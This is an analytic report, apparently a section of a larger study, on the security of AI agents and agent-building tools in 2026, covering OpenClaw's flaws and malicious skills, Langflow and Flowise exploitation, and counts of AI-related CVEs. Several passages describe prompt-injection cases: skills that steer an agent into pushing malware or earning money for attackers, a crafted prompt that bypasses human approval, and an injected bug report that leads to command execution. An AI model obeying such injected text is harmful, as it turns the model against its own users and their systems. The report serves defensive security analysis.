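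The fall from 17.8% to 0.43% is a factor of about 41, so agents would have to encounter about 41 times as many injected instructions for the number of successful attacks to return to its old level. That is possible over several years, because agents are spreading quickly and attackers will have more reason to write such instructions as more agents read them. The harm could also grow without more successful attacks if users responded to safer models by giving them access to their bank accounts and company systems.

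## OpenClaw: an open-source agent adopted within weeks

OpenClaw is a free agent that people run on their own computers, and its users gave it wide access from the start. By mid-May 2026, its developers had published 602 security advisories, or notices of flaws, on GitHub. The high number may mean that people adopted the software before anyone had reviewed it. It may also mean that OpenClaw's popularity attracted reviewers within weeks, when earlier products had waited months.

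### What OpenClaw does on a user's computer

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started OpenClaw as a weekend project for relaying WhatsApp messages. Willison (2026) used the code's history to trace its name changes from Warelay on 24 November 2025 to Clawdbot, then Moltbot, and finally OpenClaw at the end of January 2026.

The user messages OpenClaw through an app such as Telegram or Slack. A program called the gateway passes the message to a language model, which can respond with shell commands, file changes or web requests for OpenClaw to carry out. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, warned that unless the user isolates the agent, an attack on it could affect the entire system. Many users also connect their email, calendars and other accounts. OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* reports that OpenClaw kept passwords and access keys in unencrypted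 files, and that deleted ones could remain in backups.

According to *Agents Unleashed*, OpenClaw had few users until late January 2026, when a post on the technology site Hacker News drew attention to it. CyberInsider reported that the number of running copies rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in the last week of that month. By 15 February the project had 196,000 stars on GitHub, by Willison's count, though starring a project only bookmarks it. The University of Hong Kong's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* (2026) cites an OX Security estimate of 300,000 to 400,000 users. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes roughly one user for each of about 377,000 downloads, and many people download a program more than once.

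### A serious flaw fixed in two days

On 26 January the security company Ethiack used its AI tester, Hackian, on a running copy of OpenClaw. In under two hours, Hackian found a way for a malicious web page to take over the agent, as Branquinho (2026) describes in *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours*. RCE, or remote code execution, means running commands on someone else's computer. A link could make OpenClaw's control page connect to an attacker's server and send it the user's access token, which works like a password.

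Another company, depthfirst, found the same flaw separately. Its *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) explains that by default OpenClaw asked the user before running dangerous commands, but anyone with the token could switch that off. Keeping OpenClaw off the public internet didn't prevent the attack, because it went through the user's own browser.

Ethiack reported the flaw on the evening of 26 January and wrote a fix at the request of the project's maintainers, who added it to the main code about 51 hours after the report. The new version came out on 30 January, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). The CVE record followed on 1 February, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026). The flaw had a severity score of 8.8.

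Microsoft had needed about four months to fix EchoLeak, but comparing repair times makes OpenClaw's response look better than it was. OpenClaw's flaw was an ordinary web flaw with a simple repair, which was to make the control page ask for confirmation before connecting to a new address. Microsoft could also install its fix for every customer, while each OpenClaw user had to update.

Some users evidently didn't update. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper with a case study of OpenClaw, cites reports of about 500,000 copies reachable from the internet and more than 15,000 that an attacker could take over through known flaws. That would be about 3%, if both figures describe the same set of copies. The figures are snapshots, so they don't measure how long a typical user took to update. They also leave out copies that can't be reached from the internet, which the January flaw affected too.

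In April the security company Cyera disclosed four more serious flaws, the worst with a score of 9.6. About 245,000 copies were exposed at the time. The maintainers have since fixed all four flaws, according to Clawspiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026).

### Malicious add-ons

Users can extend OpenClaw with "skills", small packages of written instructions and sometimes programs. Most users get them from a public registry called ClawHub. OpenClaw gives a skill's instructions to the model with the same authority as the user's own, so attackers could exploit the agent through a skill without needing a flaw in its code.

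Fortune (2026) reported that within days attackers had uploaded 14 fake skills disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools. On 1 February, Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341 (12%) were malicious, according to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. All but six came from a single campaign. This shows how easily one group could upload hundreds of malicious skills to an unguarded registry, but the 12% figure is a poor measure of how many groups were trying.

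*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes a skill that claimed to fetch financial data. Its instructions called for first installing a helper program, which was malware, and the agent passed them on to the user. OpenClaw's checks on commands did not stop the malware because the user, trusting the agent, ran it personally.

After Koi's audit, OpenClaw arranged for VirusTotal to scan the skills on ClawHub. This made attacks harder but didn't end them. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported new cases, including two skills that stole information from Mac computers. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that one skill had escaped both of the registry's scanners because its file was too large for them. Two others manipulated the agent to make money for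 their creators. OpenClaw has since added an analysis tool from NVIDIA. Koi's audit covered the whole registry, but the later reports cover only a few skills, so they can't show whether malicious skills became rarer.

### Warnings and restrictions

The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* warned its users about the January flaw within days of the fix. In March the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, though several local governments were promoting an industry around it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was internally testing a product based on it. These institutions noticed the risk quickly, but only some slowed down.

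### Two readings of 602 advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues divide the first 470 advisories into three waves. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected all 602 published by 15 May, so another 132 must have appeared after the third wave:

| Period in 2026 | Advisories | Per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12.5 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 5.4 |
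| 16 April to 15 May | 132 | 4.4 |

The threefold rise in disclosures in the second half of February, and the fall that followed, more likely reflect how many people were looking for flaws than changes in OpenClaw's security. In mid-February AISLE, a company that searches for flaws with AI, wrote that very few people were auditing OpenClaw, and its own system had found 15 of the first 73 flaws. Ethiack, depthfirst and AISLE all sell security testing, so finding a flaw in the most talked-about agent of the year helped advertise their services.

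The dates also favour this reading. Ethiack tested OpenClaw 63 days after the first code, the same week the agent became popular. The first independent analyses of MCP took four to five months to appear, and Aim reported EchoLeak 14 months after Microsoft released Copilot.

But the same dates show that nobody had reviewed OpenClaw properly before people installed it. Two companies independently found the January flaw within days, one of them in under two hours, so even a brief test before the surge would probably have caught it. Anyone who installed OpenClaw that week before the new version came out had a copy that an attacker could take over with a single link.

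Some of the mistakes were basic. OpenClaw lets the user list the people who may give the agent orders. In the version for the chat service Nextcloud Talk, the program accepted a match with either the sender's permanent account name or their display name, so a stranger could change their display name to "alice" and command Alice's agent. Suwansathit and colleagues count 13 advisories for this mistake across different messaging services, because programmers had written a separate check for each. The developers even had an automated test for the Telegram version confirming that a username was enough to gain access, which they reversed when they fixed the flaw.

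Suwansathit and colleagues say one shared check would have prevented all 13. There were therefore fewer separate mistakes than advisories, but the number of advisories also reflects a design that handled trust decisions separately in each part.

The project was also changing very fast. By mid-February it had taken in 10,000 changes from 600 contributors, about 120 changes a day, and any change could add a flaw that earlier reviewers could not have seen. During the second wave, new reports arrived while the maintainers were still adding fixes from the first, so the backlog was probably growing for at least those two weeks.

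Most of the flaws on the list, however, have been fixed. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* identifies the code change that fixed the flaw for 472 of the 602 advisories (78%), and some of the others may also have been fixed in ways that were harder to trace. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Jerry Gamblin, a security engineer who tracks the advisories, added the fixed versions to his website after researchers pointed out that people could mistake the count for the number of unfixed flaws.

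Counting CVEs would have given a very different result. Gooding reports that VulnCheck listed 170 OpenClaw advisories without a CVE identifier and asked to handle them together. MITRE objected that the procedure was for individual vulnerabilities, and one OpenClaw maintainer replied that GitHub's advisories were "fine at this stage". The tracking site Radical Notion now lists 680 OpenClaw CVEs. Some of these are probably old flaws that received identifiers late, so a later rise in OpenClaw's CVEs doesn't necessarily mean new flaws were appearing faster.

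The delay before OpenClaw's first independent test was short, but the agent still came into wide use before that test. Neither fact shows that the gap between deployment and security work is widening. OpenClaw is also a poor guide to other agents, because its fame attracted reviewers and most small agents never become famous. OpenClaw itself seems to have received little scrutiny in its first two months, when it had few users.

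Most of the flaws are familiar. The two most common types among the CVEs are incorrect and missing authorisation. Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the text the model reads, where prompt injection occurs. This suggests much of the problem is temporary. But the low number doesn't mean prompt injection is rare, because advisories list bugs in OpenClaw's code, not the model's own weaknesses.

### What changed by the autumn

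Steinberger announced in February that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would take over the project. When OpenClaw announced its partnership with VirusTotal, it also named an outside security adviser, Jamieson O'Reilly, and promised an audit of all its code and a formal process for reporting flaws.

Trail of Bits, which had earlier audited Comet, audited OpenClaw under an OpenAI programme for open-source software. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them high severity and none critical, and that the maintainers fixed all the actionable problems. Radical Notion rates 251 of OpenClaw's 680 CVEs, or 37%, as high or critical, compared with 8% in the audit. If Trail of Bits graded flaws in a similar way, serious ones had become harder to find. That is encouraging, but it is one audit, and reviewers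 often grade the same flaw differently.

The rate of advisories gives less reason for optimism. By May it had fallen about two-thirds from its February peak, but only to its starting level. Trail of Bits also found that permissions didn't always carry over correctly when a request passed through several steps, the same general kind of problem as the early ones. On 26 September, five days after ClawBeat reported the audit, a new CVE record appeared for a high-severity flaw. The flaw was missing authorisation in OpenClaw's connection to Slack, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026).

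OpenClaw's default settings changed less than its code. Version 2.0, released on 30 August, made OpenClaw easier to install and added an isolated environment for running untrusted code, but this is off by default. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) explains that the release also added a store for passwords and keys, which it doesn't encrypt on disk. OX Security had criticised unencrypted storage seven months earlier. Easier installation brings in people with less technical knowledge, who are the least likely to find and change such settings.

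### The dates for OpenClaw

| Event | Date | Days after release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release of the first code | 24 November 2025 | 0 |
| Wide adoption | Last week of January 2026 | About 65 |
| First independent security analysis | By 26 January 2026 | 63 |
| Fix for the first serious flaw | 30 January 2026 | 67 |
| First serious CVE | 1 February 2026 | 69 |
| Exploitation of a listed flaw | None in CISA's catalogue | |

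The last row makes OpenClaw look safer than it was. According to Radical Notion, working attack code is public for 40 of OpenClaw's CVEs. Attackers were distributing malware through ClawHub by 1 February, the day the first serious CVE appeared.

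## Langflow and Flowise: attacks on software for building agents

By August 2026, CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities had six entries for Langflow, a free tool for building agents, and none for OpenClaw. Researchers have dated the attacks on Langflow well enough to show how quickly attackers exploit a newly published flaw and how long they keep using it.

### What a Langflow server holds

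Langflow and Flowise let people build an agent by dragging blocks onto a screen and connecting them. A block might be a language model, a database or the user's own code. When the agent runs, the server runs the blocks and logs in to the outside services they need, so it has to store the passwords and keys. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) mentions keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud, as well as database connections. An intruder who can run commands on the server can copy these and use them to enter the company's other systems.

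Many of the servers are easy to reach. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) reports that Langflow's standard setup puts the server on the internet, where outsiders can try an agent without installing anything. All three writers work for VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited flaws.

The server runs code that users give it, so checking who they are is very important. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) explains that Langflow's automatic login setting made users superusers without asking them to sign in. A note in the code warned that the setting was only for development, but it stayed on by default until version 1.13, released on 22 October 2026.

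### From advisory to attack in 20 hours

The first Langflow flaw that attackers are known to have used was a missing login check on a function that tested whether a user's code was valid. Anyone who could reach the server could use the function to run their own code. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) says the flaw was published on 7 April 2025. VulnCheck listed it as exploited five days later.

Attackers were faster the next year. CVE-2026-33017 was in a Langflow function that lets outsiders run agents their owner has made public. An outsider could send the server an altered agent containing new code, and the server would run it. The advisory appeared on GitHub on the evening of 17 March 2026. Within hours, Sysdig, a cloud security company, set up deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, and it recorded the first attempt about 20 hours after the advisory. Nobody had yet published attack code,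 but the advisory evidently gave attackers enough information by naming the function and explaining the flaw. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) reports that an attacker took sensitive data from a decoy just under 25 hours after the advisory.

Sysdig contrasts the 20 hours with the roughly 20 days that a typical organisation takes to install a patch. Prompt patching might not have helped here, though. Expel, another security company, says version 1.9.0 fixed the flaw, and CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates that version to 14 April. If both are right, users had no finished release to install for four weeks, and to be safe they had to block the function or take the server off the internet.

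The 20-hour figure shows how quickly the fastest attackers acted, but gives little indication of how many there were. Sysdig saw attacks from six internet addresses in the first two days. It thinks four of them probably belonged to one operator and the other two to another, so there may have been only two attackers. Sysdig sells software that detects intrusions as they happen, which is the defence it recommends when there is no time to patch.

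### Attacks on flaws with an old fix

Other attacks came long after a fix. *Metasploit Ships Six Exploit Modules for Langflow* (Ferris, 2026) mentions more than 1,400 recorded attacks on another critical flaw, CVE-2026-105740. The site Ferris writes for had counted 1,423 attempts between 19 September and mid-October. Version 1.9.0, which fixed the flaw, had been available since April, so the first recorded attacks came five months after the fix.

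An attacker can exploit such an old flaw only if some users haven't updated. Reiter and colleagues found hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers on the internet. More than a year after the missing login check of 2025 was made public, an attacker used it to get into a VulnCheck decoy and later mined cryptocurrency on the machine. Posts collected by Intruder describe an attack through the same flaw in November 2026, in which the attacker looked for keys to AI services. The attack came from an address that Microsoft had linked to a campaign run by AI agents.

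Attackers can probably act within a day, and some users probably take more than a year to patch. But a long delay before the first known attack can mean that nobody was watching for attacks. CrowdSec, which collects reports of attacks from its users, first saw attempts to exploit CVE-2026-33497 on 19 August 2026, at least four months after the fix, but it had only started looking for them on 3 August.

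VulnCheck's own dates have the same problem. An attacker took over one of its decoys on 20 May through a flaw that it listed as exploited on 8 June, the day its staff investigated the machine. CISA can take much longer:

| Langflow flaw | Added to VulnCheck's list | Added to CISA's catalogue | Days between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-3248 | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 | 23 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 | 118 |
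| CVE-2026-0770 | 14 February 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 157 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 6 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | 26 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 | 11 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 | 0 |

Langflow's developers released the fix for the flaw in the second row in December 2025, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026). By VulnCheck's date, attackers were using the flaw within two months. Someone who relied on CISA's date would get about five months and might wrongly conclude that attackers had been slow.

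CISA's catalogue also leaves out many exploited flaws. By mid-August VulnCheck listed 12 for Langflow, twice as many as CISA. At the end of that month attackers began targeting a thirteenth, CVE-2026-0768. *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's decoys recorded more than 50 attempts within a few hours and 360 by the following day, many of them searching for OpenAI and Amazon keys. The flaw behind the 1,423 attempts brings the total to 14, while CISA still listed six on 30 October.

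### The same functions, fixed and broken again

Langflow's developers fixed the missing login check in version 1.3.0, in 2025. But according to Ferris, the function that tests users' code had another critical flaw, which let anyone with an account run code on the server in versions up to 1.10.0. Version 1.9.0 included a fix for the function for public agents, but strangers could still run code through it until at least version 1.9.3. The remaining flaw had the maximum severity score of 10.0.

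Requiring an account was also less of an obstacle on servers with automatic login, where a visitor presumably gets an account just by connecting.

Flowise has a similar history. Expel describes two flaws from 2025 in a feature that starts a local MCP server from user-entered settings. In one, CVE-2025-59528, Flowise passed the settings to a function that runs text as code. In the other, the settings could reach the command shell. Flowise, too, had weak login protection by default, so a stranger on the same network might be able to enter the settings. Expel warns that one missed check could make a patch ineffective, and recommends isolating the feature from the rest of the server.

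A weakness that comes back after repeated fixes, in a product owned by a company as rich as IBM, looks structural. The cause is the design of these tools rather than the language model. They exist to run other people's code, and their makers chose default settings that let newcomers start without a password. Langflow's developers could have turned off automatic login in April 2025, when attackers first exploited the missing check, but they waited another 18 months. This part of the gap was temporary in the sense that a known and fairly simple change could reduce it, but it still lasted a long time.

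The change won't help users who stay on older versions. On 22 October the developers also released version 1.12.8, which still had automatic login on by default and still contained two critical flaws that only version 1.13 fixes.

### How much AI software attackers exploit

Expel went through the CVEs it tracks for AI products in the late summer of 2026. It counted 11 AI-related entries in CISA's catalogue:

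| Product | Entries added in 2025 | Entries added from January to 19 August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Langflow | 1 | 5 |
| LiteLLM | 0 | 2 |
| Trivy | 0 | 1 |
| Ray | 0 | 1 |
| MLflow | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 10 |

A rise from one in the first year to ten in less than eight months of the second is probably too large for better records alone to explain, but it involves few products. Half of the ten are flaws in Langflow. Expel included Trivy, a security scanner with no particular connection to AI, because the attack on it is relevant to LiteLLM. VulnCheck also set up its Langflow decoys in 2026, which must have revealed some attacks that would have gone unnoticed the year before. This objection is weaker here than it is for counts of flaws, though, because decoys don't create attackers.

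Expel's own conclusion is reassuring. The company tracked more than 1,250 CVEs for about 50 AI products, found evidence that 4.2% had been exploited, and complained that headlines about exploits sensationalise the weaknesses of AI tools. Expel sells protection from attacks, so a low estimate is somewhat against its interest, but it also sells help in deciding which flaws to fix first.

The 4.2% rate is unreliable. It comes from 33 flaws in ten products, which together account for about 770 of the CVEs. Expel listed three flaws for each of nine products and six for Langflow. A full count is unlikely to find exactly three flaws in each of nine products, so these look like the top entries Expel chose to describe. Expel also accepted demonstration code and high EPSS scores as evidence, and neither shows that an attack has taken place. On the other hand, VulnCheck listed twice as many Langflow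 flaws as Expel at about the same time.

Counting only the 11 entries in CISA's catalogue gives a stricter minimum of 0.9% of the 1,250. The share differs greatly between products. Expel tracked 121 CVEs for Langflow, and VulnCheck counted 12 flaws that attackers had used, or about one in ten.

Attackers ignore most published flaws in AI software, as Expel says. But the percentage of flaws that are attacked can fall while attacks increase, because researchers who publish hundreds of minor flaws raise the total without revealing much that attackers can use. The lack of attacks on most flaws in Gradio, a tool for building web pages around models, doesn't make a company running Langflow safer.

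### What the EPSS figures for Claude mean

Expel also tracked 50 CVEs associated with Claude. All of them concern the tools that let the model act, such as Claude Code, not the model itself. Expel singled out three, with EPSS scores of 30.23%, 22.97% and 0.97%. Updates to Claude Code fix all three.

The first score means there was roughly a 30% chance that someone would try to exploit that flaw within 30 days. It doesn't measure the share of users who would be attacked or the chance that an attack would succeed. If the three estimates were right and attempts on each flaw were independent, there was a 47% chance that someone would try to exploit at least one of them in that period.

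Nor does a score show whether anyone has exploited a flaw already, as a few of Expel's figures make clear:

| Flaw | EPSS score | In CISA's catalogue by 19 August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | 100% | Yes |
| Flowise, CVE-2025-59528 | 90.18% | No |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 | 30.23% | No |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-55255 | 29.05% | Yes |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-9198 | 17.35% | Yes |
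| OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253 | 8.02% | No |

In several of these rows, the score is a poor guide to whether attackers had already used the flaw. The Claude Code flaw has a slightly higher score than a Langflow flaw that attackers had used since June. The Flowise flaw has a score of 90%, but Expel gives no date for an attack on it.

### Attacks that need a model to go wrong

All 12 Langflow flaws on VulnCheck's list are types that programmers knew about long before language models, such as missing login checks and unchecked file paths. The same is true of the two LiteLLM flaws in CISA's catalogue, which are SQL injection and command injection. An attacker exploits these flaws by sending a request to the server, and doesn't need a model to process any text or make a mistake.

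Flaws that involve a model's behaviour can get CVEs. CVE-2026-110193, one of the four flaws that IBM announced in October, lets a user with a basic account make Langflow's built-in AI assistant produce code that runs commands on the server. The Hacker News reports no attacks that use it. Expel calls prompt injection the most severe category for Claude, but none of the 11 entries Expel found in CISA's catalogue is a flaw in Claude.

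Attackers have good reason to prefer ordinary software flaws to prompt injection while hundreds of servers will expose their keys in response to a single request. The attack on Langflow's public agents needed one request and no password, and it would work on any unpatched server. An injected instruction may fail, and the attacker may never learn why.

But attacks on models would also be much harder to record. Sysdig and VulnCheck used decoy servers, which wait for strangers to connect. An injected instruction works only if an agent reads it, so a decoy for such attacks would need an agent with a mailbox, tools and a steady supply of ordinary tasks.

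Real victims could easily miss these attacks too. Sysdig's detection rules flag suspicious behaviour, such as a program reading a password file or contacting an attacker's known server, so they would catch a misled agent that did either. But an agent that forwarded a confidential document would be using its own account and its usual email tool, and the logs might show nothing unusual. Even if the company noticed, the attack might not qualify for CISA's catalogue.

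The lack of recorded prompt injection attacks in these catalogues is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare. The catalogues would probably lack these records whether attackers rarely tried prompt injection or succeeded fairly often without anyone noticing. If developers fix the weaknesses that are easier to exploit, attackers will have more reason to try injection, and decoys like today's would mostly fail to detect it.

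## The count of AI-related CVEs and what it leaves out

People who say the gap is widening usually cite the number of published flaws rather than attacks. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report for Trend Micro, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues counted 2,130 AI-related CVEs for 2025, 34.6% more than the year before. They write that the growth and severity of these flaws "widen the gap between rapid AI adoption and security readiness". But about half of the increase only matched the growth in CVEs for all software, and most of the flaws they counted have little to do with agents.

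### What counts as AI-related

CVE records have no field that marks a flaw as AI-related, so anyone who wants a total has to identify the relevant records first. Girnus and colleagues searched for keywords, had a language model check the matches, and sorted the results into eight groups. One flaw can belong to several groups.

Graphics chips and AI hardware, including the drivers for Nvidia's chips, are the largest group, with 51.4% of the total since 2018. People also use those chips for video games, and a driver flaw may affect a gamer as much as an AI company. Trend Micro gives no 2025 figure for this group in its list of annual changes, but it forecasts 1,000 to 1,300 CVEs for 2026 and describes that as a rise of 10% to 43%, which implies about 909 in 2025.

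| Group | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graphics chips and AI hardware | About 750 | About 909 | 21.6% |
| Language model tools and applications | 419 | 756 | 80.4% |
| Agentic AI | 74 | 263 | 255.4% |
| All AI-related CVEs | 1,583 | 2,130 | 34.6% |
| All CVEs | 40,844 | 48,164 | 17.9% |

Only about one in eight of the AI-related CVEs in 2025 concerned agents, and that group grew much faster than the rest. The rise in agent CVEs from 74 to 263 is therefore better evidence about agents than the figure for all AI-related CVEs, though it starts from a small number.

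The sorting also puts some CVEs in the wrong group. Trend Micro's group for MCP servers has 102 CVEs, 95 from 2025 and none from 2024. If those figures are right, the other seven date from 2023 or earlier, before MCP existed.

Other researchers define AI-related flaws more narrowly and get lower totals. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used AI agents to classify about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 and found that 1.57% were relevant to AI, compared with Trend Micro's 3.3% for the same years. Only 0.52% of Maugeri's records concerned attacks on AI as such, and most of the other AI-relevant records described traditional flaws in software that AI products depend on. Fluency Security (2025) counted only flaws specific to AI and found four in all of 2024, all prompt injection, and 13 in part of 2025.

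| Source | Period | What counted | CVEs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluency Security | Part of 2025 | Flaws specific to AI | 13 |
| Maugeri | 2021 to 2025 | Attacks on AI as such | About 670 |
| Maugeri | 2021 to 2025 | Anything relevant to AI | About 2,000 |
| Girnus and colleagues | 2021 to 2025 | Eight groups, including chip drivers | 5,513 |

### The rise compared with all CVEs

If AI-related CVEs had grown only as fast as all CVEs, there would have been about 1,867 in 2025. General growth accounts for 284 of the 547 additional AI-related CVEs, and the other 263 reflect growth specific to AI. The AI share of all CVEs rose from 3.87% to 4.42%, a much smaller increase than the 34.6% rise in the number of AI-related CVEs.

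Trend Micro calls this an acceleration, but that is hard to reconcile with its own figures. AI-related CVEs rose by 129% in 2024, so growth slowed sharply in 2025. The AI share rose by 1.52 percentage points in 2024 and by 0.55 in 2025. The number rated critical fell from 141 to 124, although the number rated high rose from 343 to 517. These severity figures are uncertain because only 53.5% of the AI-related CVEs since 2018 have a severity score.

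Girnus and colleagues projected between 2,800 and 3,600 AI-related CVEs for 2026. Trend Micro's TrendAI promotional page, *AI Raises the Stakes. Win the VulnOps Game*, gives only the upper figure. It also says that 48.9% of AI CVEs are rated high or critical, but that percentage excludes CVEs without a score. With those included, the share is 26.2%.

Kaspersky's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* (2026) reports 935 vulnerabilities in the second quarter of 2026, ten times as many as in the last quarter of 2025. That implies about 94 in the earlier quarter, whereas Trend Micro's average for 2025 was more than 500 a quarter, so the two companies are evidently counting different things.

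One product, OpenClaw, may explain a good part of the surge. Kaspersky's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* (2026) mentions more than 200 CVEs for OpenClaw in that quarter, which would be over a fifth of the 935. OpenClaw had very few users before late January. GitHub's expanded cataloguing in 2026 also pushed AI counts up.

### Dividing by the number of systems

Comparing AI-related CVEs with all CVEs accounts for general changes in how people find and publish flaws, but not for growth in the number of AI systems. If the number of deployed AI systems grew by more than 34.6% in 2025, the number of AI-related CVEs per system fell.

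The number of CVEs per AI system quite possibly fell in 2025. Censys's scans found exposed AI infrastructure growing at a rate equivalent to about 92% a year. If deployment grew that fast in 2025, CVEs per system fell by about 30%, though Censys measured a later period. For agents, the ratio fell only if deployment grew by more than 255%. The rapid growth in MCP downloads makes that plausible but doesn't establish it.

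A lower ratio wouldn't necessarily be good news, though. A CVE describes a flaw in a program, and every unpatched copy of that program has it. Suppose there are ten equally popular products, and each flaw affects one of them:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployed systems | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Systems running each product | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| CVEs published | 20 | 27 |
| CVEs per 1,000 systems | 2.0 | 0.9 |
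| Patches needed across all systems | 20,000 | 81,000 |

CVEs per system fell by more than half, but users had four times as many patches to install. The ratio gives some indication of whether the average system is becoming safer, while the number of patches needed is closer to what an attacker cares about. Calculating either for AI requires knowing how many copies of each product are running.

### What 295 advisories contain

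In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied what kinds of flaws are in these counts. They searched GitHub's security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "gpt", "claude" and "mcp", and found 295 advisories affecting 133 software packages. They then read each package's documentation to see what the package did.

Of the 295 advisories, 35 concerned packages unrelated to language models, such as Directus, a content-management tool. Another 34 concerned packages, such as n8n, that people often use with language models but that also work without them. The other 226 were clearly about language model software. A keyword search alone would have overstated that number by nearly a third. It could also have missed flaws in AI products whose advisories didn't use any of the search terms.

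The most common types of weakness are old ones. Code injection appeared 24 times, and command injection and unsafe deserialization 22 times each. Deserialization rebuilds an object from stored data, and it's unsafe if an attacker can put commands in that data. Shifat and colleagues found no type of coding error unique to language models. Trend Micro's list is similar. Its most common type is cross-site scripting, an old web flaw, but only 664 of its 6,086 CVEs had a recorded type. Kaspersky reports that flaws of undetermined type have been the largest category in AI products every quarter since the start of 2025.

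Shifat and colleagues then drew 100 advisories at random from the 260 that were at least possibly about language models. Two of the researchers independently compared each advisory with a list of ten risks in language model applications, published by the security non-profit OWASP. Thirty-seven of the 100 advisories involved several risks.

| Risk | Advisories out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Supply chain | 44 |
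| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption of resources | 17 |
| Improper handling of the model's output | 12 |
| Poisoned data or models | 7 |
| Weaknesses in stored embeddings | 1 |

The supply chain category covers risks from components that other software relies on. GitHub's database consists largely of such components, so the count of 44 is less informative than it seems. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more autonomy or permissions than is safe, is more specific to agents. Ten advisories involved both excessive agency and prompt injection, so 28 of the 100 involved at least one of the two. Because the sample is small, the share of all 260 advisories involving excessive agency could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 26%.

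### One flaw with two labels

The same advisories contain only old types of weakness and also a lot of prompt injection because the CWE type describes the mistake in the code, while the OWASP category describes how an attacker can reach it.

Suppose a coding agent reads a bug report that contains an injected instruction. The model follows the instruction and writes an argument for one of its tools. The tool inserts that argument into a command without checking it, and the computer runs the attacker's text. The CWE type is command injection, because the tool lacks a check. The OWASP categories are prompt injection, because the attacker's text arrived through the model, and excessive agency, because the model could use such a powerful tool based on a bug report. Eight of the 20 advisories for excessive agency were also labeled command injection.

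Adding the check fixes the CVE, but the model will still follow some injected instructions and can still misuse the tool in ways the check allows. A count by CWE type makes the problem look more temporary than it is, because it records only the part that developers know how to fix. A count by OWASP category can make the problem look more permanent than it is, since a single check would have stopped many of these attacks.

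The CWE type also depends on who fills in the record. MITRE's list has had an entry for prompt injection since 2024, and some records use it. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* shows one such record from August 2026, for a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools where a crafted prompt could bypass human approval of the agent's code. Amazon fixed it with an ordinary software update, so a different analyst might have chosen an older label. According to Cisco, MITRE has also added AI examples to its old entries for SQL injection, path traversal and code injection.

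### Flaws that get no CVE

CVE counts largely leave out flaws in how a model behaves. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the clearest argument for leaving them out. It argues that a model should get a CVE only if it fails at its intended function in a way that breaks security, and if the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users fix it. In NVIDIA's view, most attacks on models meet neither condition. Hostile input can mislead any model, so a CVE would only repeat what is already well known. The one exception NVIDIA allows is a model whose training data somebody deliberately poisoned to implant a backdoor, because users can identify that model and replace it.

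This is sensible for a list meant to tell people what to patch. But it means that the most plausible structural weakness in agents, the model's inability to separate instructions from data, is counted only when someone finds a particular product that it makes exploitable, as with EchoLeak.

The CVE Program seems to be moving towards much the same position. It has had a working group on AI since August 2024, according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*. The group's draft playbook on when AI flaws should get identifiers stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than in models (CVE Board minutes, 2025). But under the program's rules, an organisation that can't decide whether something is a vulnerability should assign an identifier anyway, and the program must consider changing the rules if a consensus develops about a new kind of problem.

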